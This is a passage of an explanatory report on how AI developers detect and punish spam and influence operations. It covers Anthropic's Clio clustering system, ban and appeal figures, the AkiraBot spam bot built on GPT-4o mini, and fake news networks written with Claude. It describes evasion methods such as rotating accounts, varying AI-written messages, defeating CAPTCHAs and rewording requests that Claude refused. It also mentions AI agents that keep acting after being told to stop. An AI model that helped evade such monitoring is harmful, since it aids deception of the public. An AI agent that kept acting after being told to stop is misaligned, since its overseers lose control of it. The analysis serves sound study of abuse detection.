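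A spammer who uses ten email addresses still gets ten hashes. OpenAI suggests requiring users to log in, and says that asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces the risk further. But a copywriting website that required an ID card for a free trial would also lose many honest customers.

### Ninety spammers and 495 false alarms

High volume is a poor sign of spam because most heavy users are honest. Suppose 10,000 accounts send unusually many requests and 100 of those accounts belong to spammers. If the developer banned all 10,000, it would lose 99 honest customers for every spammer.

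So it builds a detector that also considers repeated wording and payment details. The detector catches 90% of the spammers and wrongly flags only 5% of the other accounts, which sounds quite good:

- 100 spammers × 90% = 90 correct flags
- 9,900 other accounts × 5% = 495 false alarms
- 90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15% of flagged accounts belong to spammers

The false alarms outnumber the spammers caught because 5% of the many legitimate accounts is a larger number than 90% of the few spam accounts. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for even half of the flagged accounts to belong to spammers.

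The developer could have a person check each flagged account. At ten minutes each, 585 accounts would take 97.5 hours. If the reviewer earns $30 an hour, each check costs $5, almost as much as a content farm pays for 10,000 articles from GPT-6 Luna, so catching a small spammer can easily cost the developer more than the spammer paid it.

A second automatic test would be cheaper. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 81 spammers and about 25 honest customers would fail both, so roughly three-quarters of the accounts still under suspicion would belong to spammers. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. Large honest orders also follow a template, so the weather service and a shop with 10,000 products would tend to fail both tests.

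The second test should therefore be one that honest heavy users pass, such as checking whether a customer spreads its work over dozens of free accounts, which hardly any honest company does.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic found a network of such accounts in 2024 with an internal system called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. For each conversation, Clio records a few "facets", such as the language, the number of turns and a short description of what the user wanted. It counts the turns directly, and a model writes the description.
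2. A program converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
3. A model reads a sample of conversations from each group and gives the group a title and a summary.
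4. Because there may be thousands of groups, Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, so that help with a dark comedy comes under help with writing.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, where they can colour the groups by size, growth or other features.

An ordinary classifier can find only what its designers built it to detect, but with Clio an analyst can start without a theory and notice an unusually large group of conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

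Grouping by meaning can link requests that a search for repeated text would not. One account might ask for 20 search terms about emergency plumbers, and another might ask what people type into Google when a pipe bursts. The two requests share almost no words, but their descriptions would be nearly the same. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the abusive networks they found used formats that simpler text matching would have missed.

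They also give an example of an analyst who explores the writing conversations, finds a group titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO", and flags it for review. (SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of getting pages to rank well in search results.) The title only describes what people asked for, so an honest marketing agency's conversations would be in that group too, and someone still has to look at the accounts.

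### The keyword network

According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company identified a network of automated accounts in late September 2024. The accounts used similarly structured prompts on the free version of Claude.ai to generate spam for search engine optimisation. Clio had put their conversations into one large group because many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic.

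No single conversation broke the usage policy. A florist with a new website might ask Claude for 20 phrases people use to search for wedding flowers, and Claude should help her. The network's requests looked the same and contained nothing false or dangerous. No one can tell from a list of keywords whether its owner has one shop or 300 worthless websites.

Anthropic banned the accounts after a manual review. A few authorised employees reviewed the suspicious group, investigated the accounts behind it, and concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, which the policy forbade.

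It isn't clear that the accounts were producing spam. The announcement and the paper both use the word, but the paper's fuller account of the case mentions only requests for keywords, and nobody receives or reads a list of keywords. A content farm would need such a list before ordering its articles, so the keywords may have been a step towards spam. But the ban seems to have been based mainly on how the accounts behaved, and it may have been justified even if the policy hadn't mentioned spam. The operators presumably used many free accounts to get around the usage limit on each one, which would mean they were also avoiding payment for a paid service.

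Another case from the same work supports this reading. Clio found many accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. The policy forbids that content, but Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic generally doesn't close an account for a single violation, and that it removed these accounts because they were coordinated.

Neither publication gives the number of accounts, the topic of the keywords or what the operators did with them, so it is hard to know how much spam the ban prevented. The operators could also have opened new accounts the next day. The case is better evidence that the method can find a hidden network than that it can stop one for long.

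It would probably not have found the plumber's agency. The agency sent all 500 requests from a single paying account, so there was no network to discover, and its requests would have been grouped with those of honest local businesses.

### What the 94% measures

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 model-written conversations whose categories were known. Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was similar across languages.

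The test measured whether Clio can tell what a conversation is about, not what share of spammers it catches. A request for keywords has the same topic whether or not a spammer sends it. Artificial conversations may also be easier to sort than real ones, where people change the subject or forget to mention what they want. Nobody has published a detection rate for spam networks, and Anthropic would struggle to calculate one because it doesn't know how many networks it missed.

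The researchers also compared how often Anthropic's existing classifiers had flagged the conversations in each group with how worrying Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the group. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but differed on a fair number of groups. Some of the differences were false alarms by the classifiers, which had flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs and people discussing the fighting strength of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers had also missed some sexually explicit text when users asked for it as a translation. The researchers treated Claude's rating as correct, so any mistakes by Claude would distort the comparison.

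Tamkin and colleagues list several other limits. Clio can't determine what a user intends, prove that a kind of abuse is absent, or show what happens to the text after the conversation ends. It also wouldn't detect a task that someone splits between different companies' models. If an agency ordered 100 of its town pages from each of five developers, each developer would see only a fifth of them.

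### Two versions of Clio

Anthropic presents Clio as a way to study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. The research version has four privacy protections. A model leaves private details out of its descriptions of individual conversations and out of its summaries of groups of conversations. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the summaries and deletes groups that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data remained after these steps.

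Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for enforcement. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that this version's results "can be linked back to individual accounts" and that only a small number of authorised staff can view them. According to Tamkin and colleagues, this version also skips the minimum group size and the final check.

Account monitoring could hardly work with a minimum group size, which protects the privacy of someone with an unusual problem but would also hide a spammer who runs everything through three accounts. It also needs to identify accounts so that Anthropic can ban them.

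A florist who asked for keywords that September may therefore have ended up in the same group as the network, and an employee might then have read her conversation. That is a modest intrusion if the reviewer takes no further action, and banning accounts without reading anything would be worse for her. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based only on Clio's groups. Keeping that promise takes a lot of work when there are millions of accounts to check.

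### From a warning to a ban

Penalties usually start small. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a procedure the company currently applies to risky requests about biology and chemistry. OpenAI first delays a suspicious user's answers while it runs extra checks. If an organisation repeatedly triggers the classifier at a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off access to the model. OpenAI has published no such timetable for spam.

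Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy. For API customers, it bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account, which suits a business whose users occasionally misbehave. It may also put an organisation on hold because of "unusual activity". Its members can then request a review. A banned user can log in to appeal, export data or delete the account, though the violation behind the ban may limit which data they can export.

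Warnings help an honest customer more than a spammer. A shop that has misunderstood the rules can correct its program and carry on, but a content farm learns that Anthropic has noticed it and has time to open accounts elsewhere before it loses its current one. When Anthropic has good evidence of a coordinated network, as it did in 2024, an immediate ban makes more sense.

### 11.4 million bans in six months

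Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic updated the page with the figure for the next six months, 11.4 million. The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The appeals figures for late 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page where the campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces official figures.

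| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more generous.

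The appeal figures give a rough range for the number of wrongful bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, so there were presumably at least that many wrongful ones. If the 11% success rate for appeals applied to everyone it banned, there would have been 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and someone who runs 1,000 automated accounts is unlikely to appeal each ban. But some honest people don't appeal either, since they can sign up with a competitor in a few minutes.

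None of these reports breaks the bans down by cause, so the number of spammers among the 11.4 million could be small or very large. The total also includes bans for reasons other than misuse. In August 2025, Anthropic listed only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban, but by January 2026 it had added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Part of the increase could therefore come from bans on people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

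The September 2026 edition of the company's reports on individual cases (Anthropic, 2026) covers seven areas of harm, including influence operations and scams, but not spam.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's filing to go public, that rule-breaking customers brought in roughly 5% to 7% of the company's revenue between January and September 2026. That gives the company a financial reason to be lenient, but the incentive should be weak for spam because text sells for so little. A content farm that ordered a million articles from a model at GPT-6 Luna's prices would bring in only $563.

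### Customers whose text the developer doesn't keep

Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, don't want an AI developer to keep their text because it may contain patients' records or clients' account details. OpenAI offers approved customers Zero Data Retention, under which it keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers after processing a request. A second option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also leaves the text out of the monitoring logs but lets customers use features that need storage.

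OpenAI can still check each request as it passes through, but it acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers evaluate every interaction separately. Such checks are enough to catch a request for a poison recipe, but they are almost useless against the 500 town pages, because each check covers one harmless page and OpenAI then discards the text.

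In the same announcement, OpenAI previewed a remedy called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and report the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI, without showing the text to its employees. OpenAI could use this to find spam templates, but the risks it mentions are more serious, such as people who probe its safeguards or AI agents that keep acting after being told to stop.

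A professional spammer would find it hard to get these privacy options because OpenAI has to approve each customer. Spam is more likely to come from the users of a respectable company that has approval, such as a large website builder with millions of users. OpenAI makes such companies responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. The website builder has the pages and can compare them, so if it checks, it can notice 500 copies more easily than OpenAI can.

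European customers who want OpenAI to store their text in Europe must have approval for Zero Data Retention, Modified Abuse Monitoring or one of two newer arrangements. Some companies will therefore give up ordinary monitoring to keep their data in Europe, even if they wouldn't have minded being monitored.

### Resellers and cloud providers

A reseller sits between the developer and the person who wants the text. If the reseller is authorised, Anthropic still holds that person to its usage policy, but monitoring is harder. Tamkin and colleagues ran the enforcement version of Clio on a subset of "first-party" API traffic, which customers send directly to Anthropic. They did not run it on traffic through another company's cloud.

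Unauthorised resellers are worse, because they have no reason to pass on identifiers. If someone opens several Claude accounts and sells access to 200 strangers, the strangers look like a few busy customers. If one of them is a spammer, the 500 town pages will be mixed up with other people's homework and personal letters. Anthropic did find some resellers through Clio in 2024, when it noticed a large amount of suspicious traffic from a handful of accounts. It investigated and removed the accounts, which also cut off the spammers among the resellers' customers and anybody who had bought access in good faith.

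### Licences for models that anyone can download

Developers cannot monitor the use of open-weight models, so they can only set rules through the licence. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 (2024) and Google's terms for Gemma 3 (2025) both prohibit spam without defining it. Meta forbids people to generate, promote or further distribute spam, and lists this under deceiving or misleading others. Google prohibits using the model to promote or facilitate spam, but treats it as a form of abuse or disruption of services.

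OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025 under Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence does not restrict how people use the software, and the model's short usage policy only asks them to obey the law. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, has the similarly permissive MIT licence. The roofer who wants to email 2,000 homeowners in Ohio could therefore use either model without breaking its licence, provided he follows the American rules on commercial email. With Llama or Gemma, he would be as unsure about what "spam" covers as he is with ChatGPT.

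OpenAI forbids spam on its own service but permits it, where legal, with a model that it gives away. Banning spam with that model would change little for a content farm that runs it on its own computers, since OpenAI wouldn't know what the farm writes. Meta has the same problem with its ban on spam with Llama. Such a ban matters more to companies with lawyers. A marketing firm that wants to build a product on Llama will read the policy before it starts, and may drop a feature that looks like a spam tool.

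But many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them. That company receives the requests, so it can monitor accounts in much the same way as OpenAI or Anthropic. It can also write its own ban on spam, even if the model's licence has none. Each company decides whether to spend money on enforcing its ban, and a content farm can look for one that doesn't.

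## AkiraBot: personalised spam sent through OpenAI's API

AkiraBot was a program that left advertising messages on small businesses' websites, using a model from OpenAI to write a new message for each business. Alex Delamotte and Jim Walter, researchers at the security company SentinelOne, described it in April 2025 in SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*. They chose the name because "Akira" appeared in many of the web addresses it advertised. They had found archives of its code and logs, which are unusually good evidence of what the operators asked the model to do. Nobody has publicly identified the operators.

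The messages promised to get the recipient's website onto the first page of search results for about $30 a month. SentinelLABS called the service low-quality, and 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* called it a scam. The operators first targeted Shopify shops, then added sites built with GoDaddy, Wix and Squarespace. They sent the messages through contact forms and later through live-chat windows as well. A small business can hardly close either of these to strangers, since some of them might be customers.

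SentinelLABS counted more than 420,000 domains (website addresses) that the bot had targeted since September 2024, and at least 80,000 where it had succeeded. The 80,000 successes come from the January 2025 archives alone, which also contained about 11,000 failures. That would be a success rate of about 88%, not the 19% you get by dividing 80,000 by 420,000, so the total number of successes may be much higher than 80,000. A success presumably means that the website accepted the message. The logs can't show whether anyone read it or bought anything.

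### A different message for every site

The bot copied some text from the target's website and combined it with the site's name and a template outlining the sales pitch. It sent this to GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages." The model's answer included a short description of the business, as if the sender had looked at the site.

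The operators' older spam was cruder. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Is Taking Spammers' Money to Pollute the Internet at Unprecedented Scale*, quotes a message to a candle company that looks like one of their fixed templates from 2023. In it, "Megan" from the Akira Team offers first-page rankings from $29.99 but never mentions candles, so the same text could have gone to any business.

Megan's message is easy to block. Once a few site owners have reported it, a filter can hash the text and reject every message with the same hash. Inserting each site's name would change the hash, but a filter that compares overlapping strings of words can still detect that nearly all the text is the same. If a model writes new sentences for every site, both methods have little to match, so one owner's report no longer helps filters block the messages sent to other sites.

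The operators still had to tell people where to buy the service. SentinelLABS lists 34 domains that they used in rotation, and considers these the easiest thing to block. If the operators used them equally, each appeared in about 12,000 messages. A filter that blocked a domain after its first hundred messages could have stopped most of the rest, until the operators registered another domain.

It isn't clear how much the model contributed to the bot's success. SentinelLABS says only that the varied text likely helped the messages get past spam filters. The bot also got past CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep programs out) and disguised the source of its traffic. Nobody has published a comparison of its results with and without AI-written messages.

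Research on email makes the model's contribution plausible. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) found that Gmail's spam filter and SpamAssassin, a free filter, were worse at detecting phishing emails after a model had reworded them. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), by Hao, Tran and colleagues, estimated that by April 2025 models were writing at least 51% of the spam in its dataset. It also found evidence that attackers used models to produce several versions of one message, as AkiraBot did. But Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to correct typos and grammar. Much of this spam may therefore have been better written but not personalised.

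Personalisation can also make a message more persuasive. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people, in which emails tailored to the recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The generic emails did equally well whether a human or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details, not smoother prose. AkiraBot's messages were less personal because they drew only on what a business said about itself on its website, and people may not respond to a sales pitch as they do to a phishing email.

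### 1.4 requests a minute

Suppose that the bot sent OpenAI one request per domain and spread the requests evenly over the roughly 210 days between September 2024 and the publication of the report. The average rate was then:

- 420,000 requests ÷ 210 days = 2,000 requests a day
- 2,000 requests ÷ 1,440 minutes ≈ 1.4 requests a minute

An ordinary rate limit would not have stopped AkiraBot. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* lists limits of 500 requests a minute and 10,000 a day for the lowest paid tier. The bot averaged a fifth of the daily limit and less than 0.3% of the per-minute limit. A customer-service chatbot for a busy online shop could easily send more requests.

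The actual requests were probably spread much less evenly, because the operators could set the bot to work on many sites at once. If they had run it only one day a week, it would have sent 14,000 requests on each of those days, more than the lowest tier's daily limit. The next tier has no daily limit, though, and OpenAI moves customers up automatically as they use and spend more. At that tier's 5,000 requests a minute, the whole campaign would have taken 84 minutes.

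The length of the campaign is also uncertain. TechSpot reported that the bot reached its 80,000 sites in four months, while Al-Sibai reported that it ran until February 2025. If the bot sent all 420,000 requests within four months, the average rises to 3,500 a day, still well below the lowest limit. Repeated attempts on the same site would raise the average further, since SentinelLABS counted each domain only once.

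The writing cost very little. At GPT-4o mini's prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and assuming 1,000 tokens of instructions and 200 tokens of message per site, the total comes to:

- 420,000 × 1,000 = 420 million input tokens, or $63
- 420,000 × 200 = 84 million output tokens, or about $50

Four customers each paying $30 for one month would have covered the $113. If the bot copied much longer passages from each website, the bill might have been several times higher, but still small for a campaign of this size. The operators also had to pay for services that helped them evade the websites' defences.

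### Sending the messages or writing them

When SentinelLABS told OpenAI about the bot, the company investigated and disabled an API key. OpenAI said in a statement, "Distributing output from our services for spam is against our policies." This wording treats sending the messages as the violation. It resembles a clause in an earlier version of OpenAI's policy, reproduced in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), under which customers could not "share output" in order to spam. The current ban on any use for spam is broader and would more clearly cover writing the messages too.

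Focusing on distribution makes sense because, as *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* pointed out in 2000, a message becomes spam when somebody mails it blindly to masses of people, whatever it contains. If a consultant looked at one candle shop's website and sent its owner one of AkiraBot's messages, the message would be an ordinary sales pitch.

For the same reason, a single prompt could not have shown that AkiraBot was sending spam. If the template included a promise of first-page rankings, as the older messages did, the model could have flagged it as something nobody can guarantee. But that problem is exaggerated advertising, which would be just as objectionable in a single email.

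The prompts would have been much more revealing when viewed together. Each website received a different message, but OpenAI received nearly the same instructions hundreds of thousands of times, with a different business in each. OpenAI was therefore better placed to notice the campaign than any website's filter. Even if it kept the text for only 30 days, it would have had about 60,000 of these prompts at any time.

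That pattern would have justified a closer look, though probably not an immediate ban, since legitimate software for writing sales emails might produce it too. The clearest evidence against AkiraBot was that it defeated tests website owners had installed to keep programs out, so its operators must have known their messages were unwelcome. OpenAI could not have learned that AkiraBot was defeating these tests from a request for marketing copy.

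### Whether OpenAI should have acted sooner

Al-Sibai criticised OpenAI because the bot had run undetected for months while its creators were "almost certainly paying" for access. She also gave the company credit for investigating as soon as it heard from the researchers.

The complaint about money is the weaker part of this criticism. OpenAI has no reason to tolerate a spammer for around $113, and the operators may not have paid the bill themselves. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, a later study of malware that relies on language models, describes a program that used API keys from an old leak of login details. AkiraBot's keys could also have been stolen.

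The delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI replied that it takes misuse seriously and is "continually improving" its systems for detecting abuse, but it didn't say whether those systems had flagged the key before SentinelLABS contacted it. If they hadn't, they missed a template that somebody reused for about six months.

SentinelLABS had the advantage of having the bot's code and its record of the websites it had spammed. OpenAI would have had to pick out the same activity from the traffic of all its customers. The SentinelLABS researchers warn in their study of malware that a harmful program's requests to a model can be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. The AkiraBot case is also weak evidence of how often OpenAI misses spammers. When OpenAI catches one by itself, outside researchers have nothing to report, so published cases will overrepresent its failures.

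OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company uses outside reports and automated methods, including hash-matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models. Hash-matching would have struggled with AkiraBot's messages, as the websites' filters did. A reasoning model that compared a few dozen of the account's prompts would have had a much better chance, since it could have detected the template and flagged that one customer was advertising the same service to many unrelated businesses. OpenAI has not explained how it uses these methods against spam.

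### After OpenAI disabled the key

Reports differ on how much OpenAI shut down. OpenAI confirmed that it had disabled one key and promised to disable "any associated assets" as its investigation continued. The Hacker News' *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (2025) reported that OpenAI had already disabled those assets, and Al-Sibai wrote that it had disabled the creators' account. This matters because a customer whose account stays open can create a new key in a few seconds. SentinelLABS had also found two keys in the archives, and each version of the bot used one of them.

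Revoking a key can stop a program like this at once, because the key is written into its code. Some operators prepare for that by using many keys. In its malware study, SentinelLABS found 284 different keys for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, in samples of one program. AkiraBot's operators had far fewer spare keys, but they could have replaced a revoked one by editing one line of code. They could also have switched to another company's model or an open-weight one, or gone back to Megan.

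SentinelLABS expected the campaign to continue as website hosts improved their defences. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1365* (2026), created in February 2026, lists four reports on the case, all from 2025, and no later activity by the same people. This is only weak evidence that they stopped. SentinelLABS had linked versions of the bot through shared API keys and login details for a service that disguised their traffic. If the operators replaced these and chose a new brand name, a shopkeeper who received their next message would have no reason to connect it with Akira.

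## Fake news sites and mass posts written with Claude

Outside researchers exposed AkiraBot using its code and logs. In three other cases, Anthropic investigated its own customers, so it could see their requests for text and some of what happened to the text afterwards. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's threat report for September, describes a network of fake news sites, a producer of false news videos and someone who requested social media posts in batches of 50. All three operations dealt with politics, but they produced text much as a commercial content farm does, and two had links to ordinary advertising.

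### Seventy newsrooms with one owner

Anthropic traced a network of about 70 sites, which posed as independent local newsrooms, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. GPT-6 Luna could write that many 800-word articles for about $5. LKM used Claude, which probably cost more, but still not much for an advertising agency.

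Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. Every prompt specified the same JSON structure, a standard format that labels the parts of a text so that software can tell the headline from the body. The prompts also specified HTML (the code that browsers turn into a web page), exact character limits, and three or four links to other pages on the same site. The network's software could then publish each article automatically.

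According to Anthropic, LKM wanted the links to raise the sites' "authority rankings" in search engines. Search engines use links to find pages and judge their importance. At three or four links per article, the network would have had about 27,000 to 36,000. But a site's owner can add as many internal links as he likes, so they probably count for much less than one link from a real newspaper. Anthropic does not report how well the sites ranked.

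The network slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. It added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. An honest editor might also ask Claude to shorten a story and adapt it for readers elsewhere, so a single request to do this is little evidence of deception. But LKM's sites also credited their articles to journalists who didn't exist, which an honest editor would have no reason to do. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake accounts, many with AI-generated portraits, helped to spread the articles.

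Only 318 of the 8,913 articles, less than 4%, concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic nevertheless describes a heavy focus on the country, and PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence* put this first among its African examples. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers with a stake in the country's conflict with Rwanda paid for some of the work, but it couldn't identify them.

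Some of the other 96% may have been for other clients. Much of it was probably filler to make the commissioned articles believable, because a site that covered only one conflict would not look like a local newspaper. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Argentina, where Facebook pages posing as news outlets carried short items of general news along with articles defending an alleged cult leader.

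### How the sites gave themselves away

A reader of one site would have had little chance of noticing the other 69, but there were links between the sites that outsiders could see. LKM had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites used the same hosting.

LKM ran its sites from a single deployment, meaning one published installation of the software behind them. According to Anthropic, the deployment's identifier ties the whole network to one account. This is stronger evidence that the sites are connected than shared hosting alone, since thousands of unrelated small businesses may rent space on the same servers, but independent newspapers on different continents wouldn't share an account.

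The timing of the articles was also suspicious. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Real rivals could hardly have found, rewritten and published the story that quickly. Newspapers can legitimately publish matching articles at the same time when they carry a story from the same news agency, but they normally credit the agency. LKM's sites instead changed the tone for each region and presented themselves as separate newsrooms.

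In August 2025, the cybersecurity firm Graphika found a similar pattern across 11 websites, according to Domino Theory's *France Identifies Network of Fake News Sites Managed by Chinese State Media*. The sites passed off AI-generated summaries and translations of content from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as their own work, but posted on CGTN's schedule, to the minute. Matching post times may not remain a useful clue, because an operator can add a random delay with one line of code, which is less work than moving 70 sites to 70 hosting accounts.

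Anthropic says it stopped the network early, before it could build a real audience, but this slightly overstates how quickly the company acted. Its publication covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so LKM kept its access to Claude for at least eleven weeks after those near-identical articles appeared.

### One hundred batches from 29 accounts

The second operator was one person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh, who used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to request invented news in Bengali from Claude. Each batch contained 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Claude could not generate images, so the operator probably used those prompts with another company's model. Other software turned the material into audio and video, and a separate script queued the videos on YouTube well in advance. The operator also planned to use the material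 in livestreams on Facebook and TikTok.

Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, from 29 Claude accounts that the operator used in rotation:

- 1,500 headlines ÷ 15 per batch = 100 batches
- 300 stories ÷ 3 per batch = 100 batches
- 100 batches ÷ 29 accounts ≈ 3.4 batches per account

The average account therefore ordered about 52 headlines and 10 stories. Even if the program had requested each of the 33 items in a batch separately, the account would have made only about 114 requests in its lifetime. Customers on the lowest paid tier could send 500 requests a minute to the model AkiraBot used. Anthropic's figures are minimums, but even if the true total were ten times higher, the average account would have ordered only 34 batches.

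A limit on each account wouldn't stop an operator who spreads the work across many accounts unless it was very low. A limit that stopped the operator after three batches would also stop a teacher who wanted a fourth worksheet, and it wouldn't reduce the operator's total output much, since the operator could open more accounts.

The 29 accounts are much easier to notice together than one at a time. A developer that groups requests by format, much as Anthropic grouped conversations to find the keyword network in 2024, would see 100 with the same unusual combination of 15, 3 and 15.

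Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to come back and has built detectors based on the operation's "behavioral signatures". It doesn't say which behaviours these are. If the detectors relied on the exact batch size, the operator could evade them by asking for 14 headlines. The language, the subject and the habit of switching accounts would be harder to change without changing the operation itself.

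### Fifty posts at a time

In Kenya, a single operator gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for exactly 50 posts for X. Many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. In several sessions, Claude also built a small tool that let the operator copy all the posts at once.

The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise Kenyan retail brands under the names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer". One job turned a promotional announcement into posts that looked like ordinary people's comments, with a link in every fifth post, or ten in a full batch of 50.

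The Kenyan operator told Claude to make the 50 posts about electricity look like spontaneous comments and not a coordinated campaign. That instruction would make posts on any subject deceptive. Ordering 50 posts is not wrong in itself, since a shoe shop could publish one a week on its own account for almost a year.

Paid posting of this kind predates the models. VICE's *Verified Twitter Users in Kenya Are Being Paid to Spread Disinformation* reports that two researchers found at least 11 campaigns in May and June 2021, with more than 23,000 tweets from 3,742 accounts. A model writing 50 posts per batch could produce that many tweets in about 460 batches.

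The accounts in the 2021 campaigns posted only about six of the tweets each, so anyone repeating the campaigns with Claude would still need thousands of accounts, or thousands of people willing to lend theirs. The platform can also remove accounts, although in 2021 Twitter acted on only a little over 100, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Inside the Shadowy World of Disinformation for Hire in Kenya*.

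### The tip from OpenAI

Anthropic found the Kenyan operator because OpenAI had shared information about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) describes this as suspected repeat misuse. Neither account explains what the person had done there, but the word "recidivist" suggests that OpenAI had acted against them before. A user banned by one developer can switch to another that sells much the same service, and sharing information between developers makes this harder.

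Sharing also helps because each company sees a different part of an operation. An AI developer can see the request for 50 posts, sometimes before anyone publishes them, but can't see the posts after they leave its service. A social network sees the posts and the accounts but not the request. In the Bangladeshi case, another AI developer may have received the 1,500 image prompts without the false stories that would have explained them.

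OpenAI describes an operation that used products from at least three companies. Meta tipped off OpenAI about a person who was using ChatGPT to write articles on African politics for publication under an invented name. The person also asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages, ADF Magazine reports.

Companies that share information about banned accounts could also spread their mistakes. If OpenAI wrongly banned a marketing agency and passed its name to Anthropic, the agency could lose access to Claude in the same week, and a successful appeal to one company wouldn't restore its account with the other. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic investigated the account itself before removing it, which makes such a mistake less likely.

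Some evidence is safer to share than a customer's name. Anthropic published a sample of LKM's fake sites and pointed partners to the deployment identifier. Search engine companies can check both without trusting Anthropic's judgment of the customer.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found at least 200 new sites in a Russian network that used open-source models. Developers can't send tips about text from these models if they never see it.

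It's also unclear whether developers exchange tips about purely commercial spam. Anthropic identified the operation, which also wrote retail posts, while investigating suspected political manipulation in Kenya. If the operator had only written fake posts praising shoes, the two companies might not have thought it worth contacting each other.

### What the model refused

Anthropic mentions no refusals in any of the three cases. This is least surprising for LKM, since rewriting an article to a fixed length, with links, is routine work for a news site. The Bangladeshi case is harder to judge because the operator called the output "fake news" in internal communications, but Anthropic doesn't say whether that phrase appeared in the prompts to Claude.

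The Kenyan case is the most awkward for Anthropic because the operator stated the deception in the request. A model that writes one town page for a plumber has no such evidence. Claude could have objected without guessing at anyone's purpose, for example by offering to write 50 posts for the brand's own account instead. Anthropic does not say whether Claude objected.

Claude refused some requests in other operations that Anthropic describes. It declined to help with parts of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, but the customer negotiated milder wording and kept building. In an operation in the Central African Republic, it refused to name real people as militants, so the user attributed the material to anonymous sources instead.

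OpenAI reports a similar result. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a campaign against a Japanese politician. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

These refusals kept the models from doing some of the worst work, but they didn't stop the operations. They may still help the people who monitor accounts, because repeated rewording of a refused request is a better reason to look at an account than a large volume of text alone.

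### How many people saw it

Anthropic rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to describe how far an influence campaign has spread. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform, and Category Six is the highest.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Category | Audience that Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|---|
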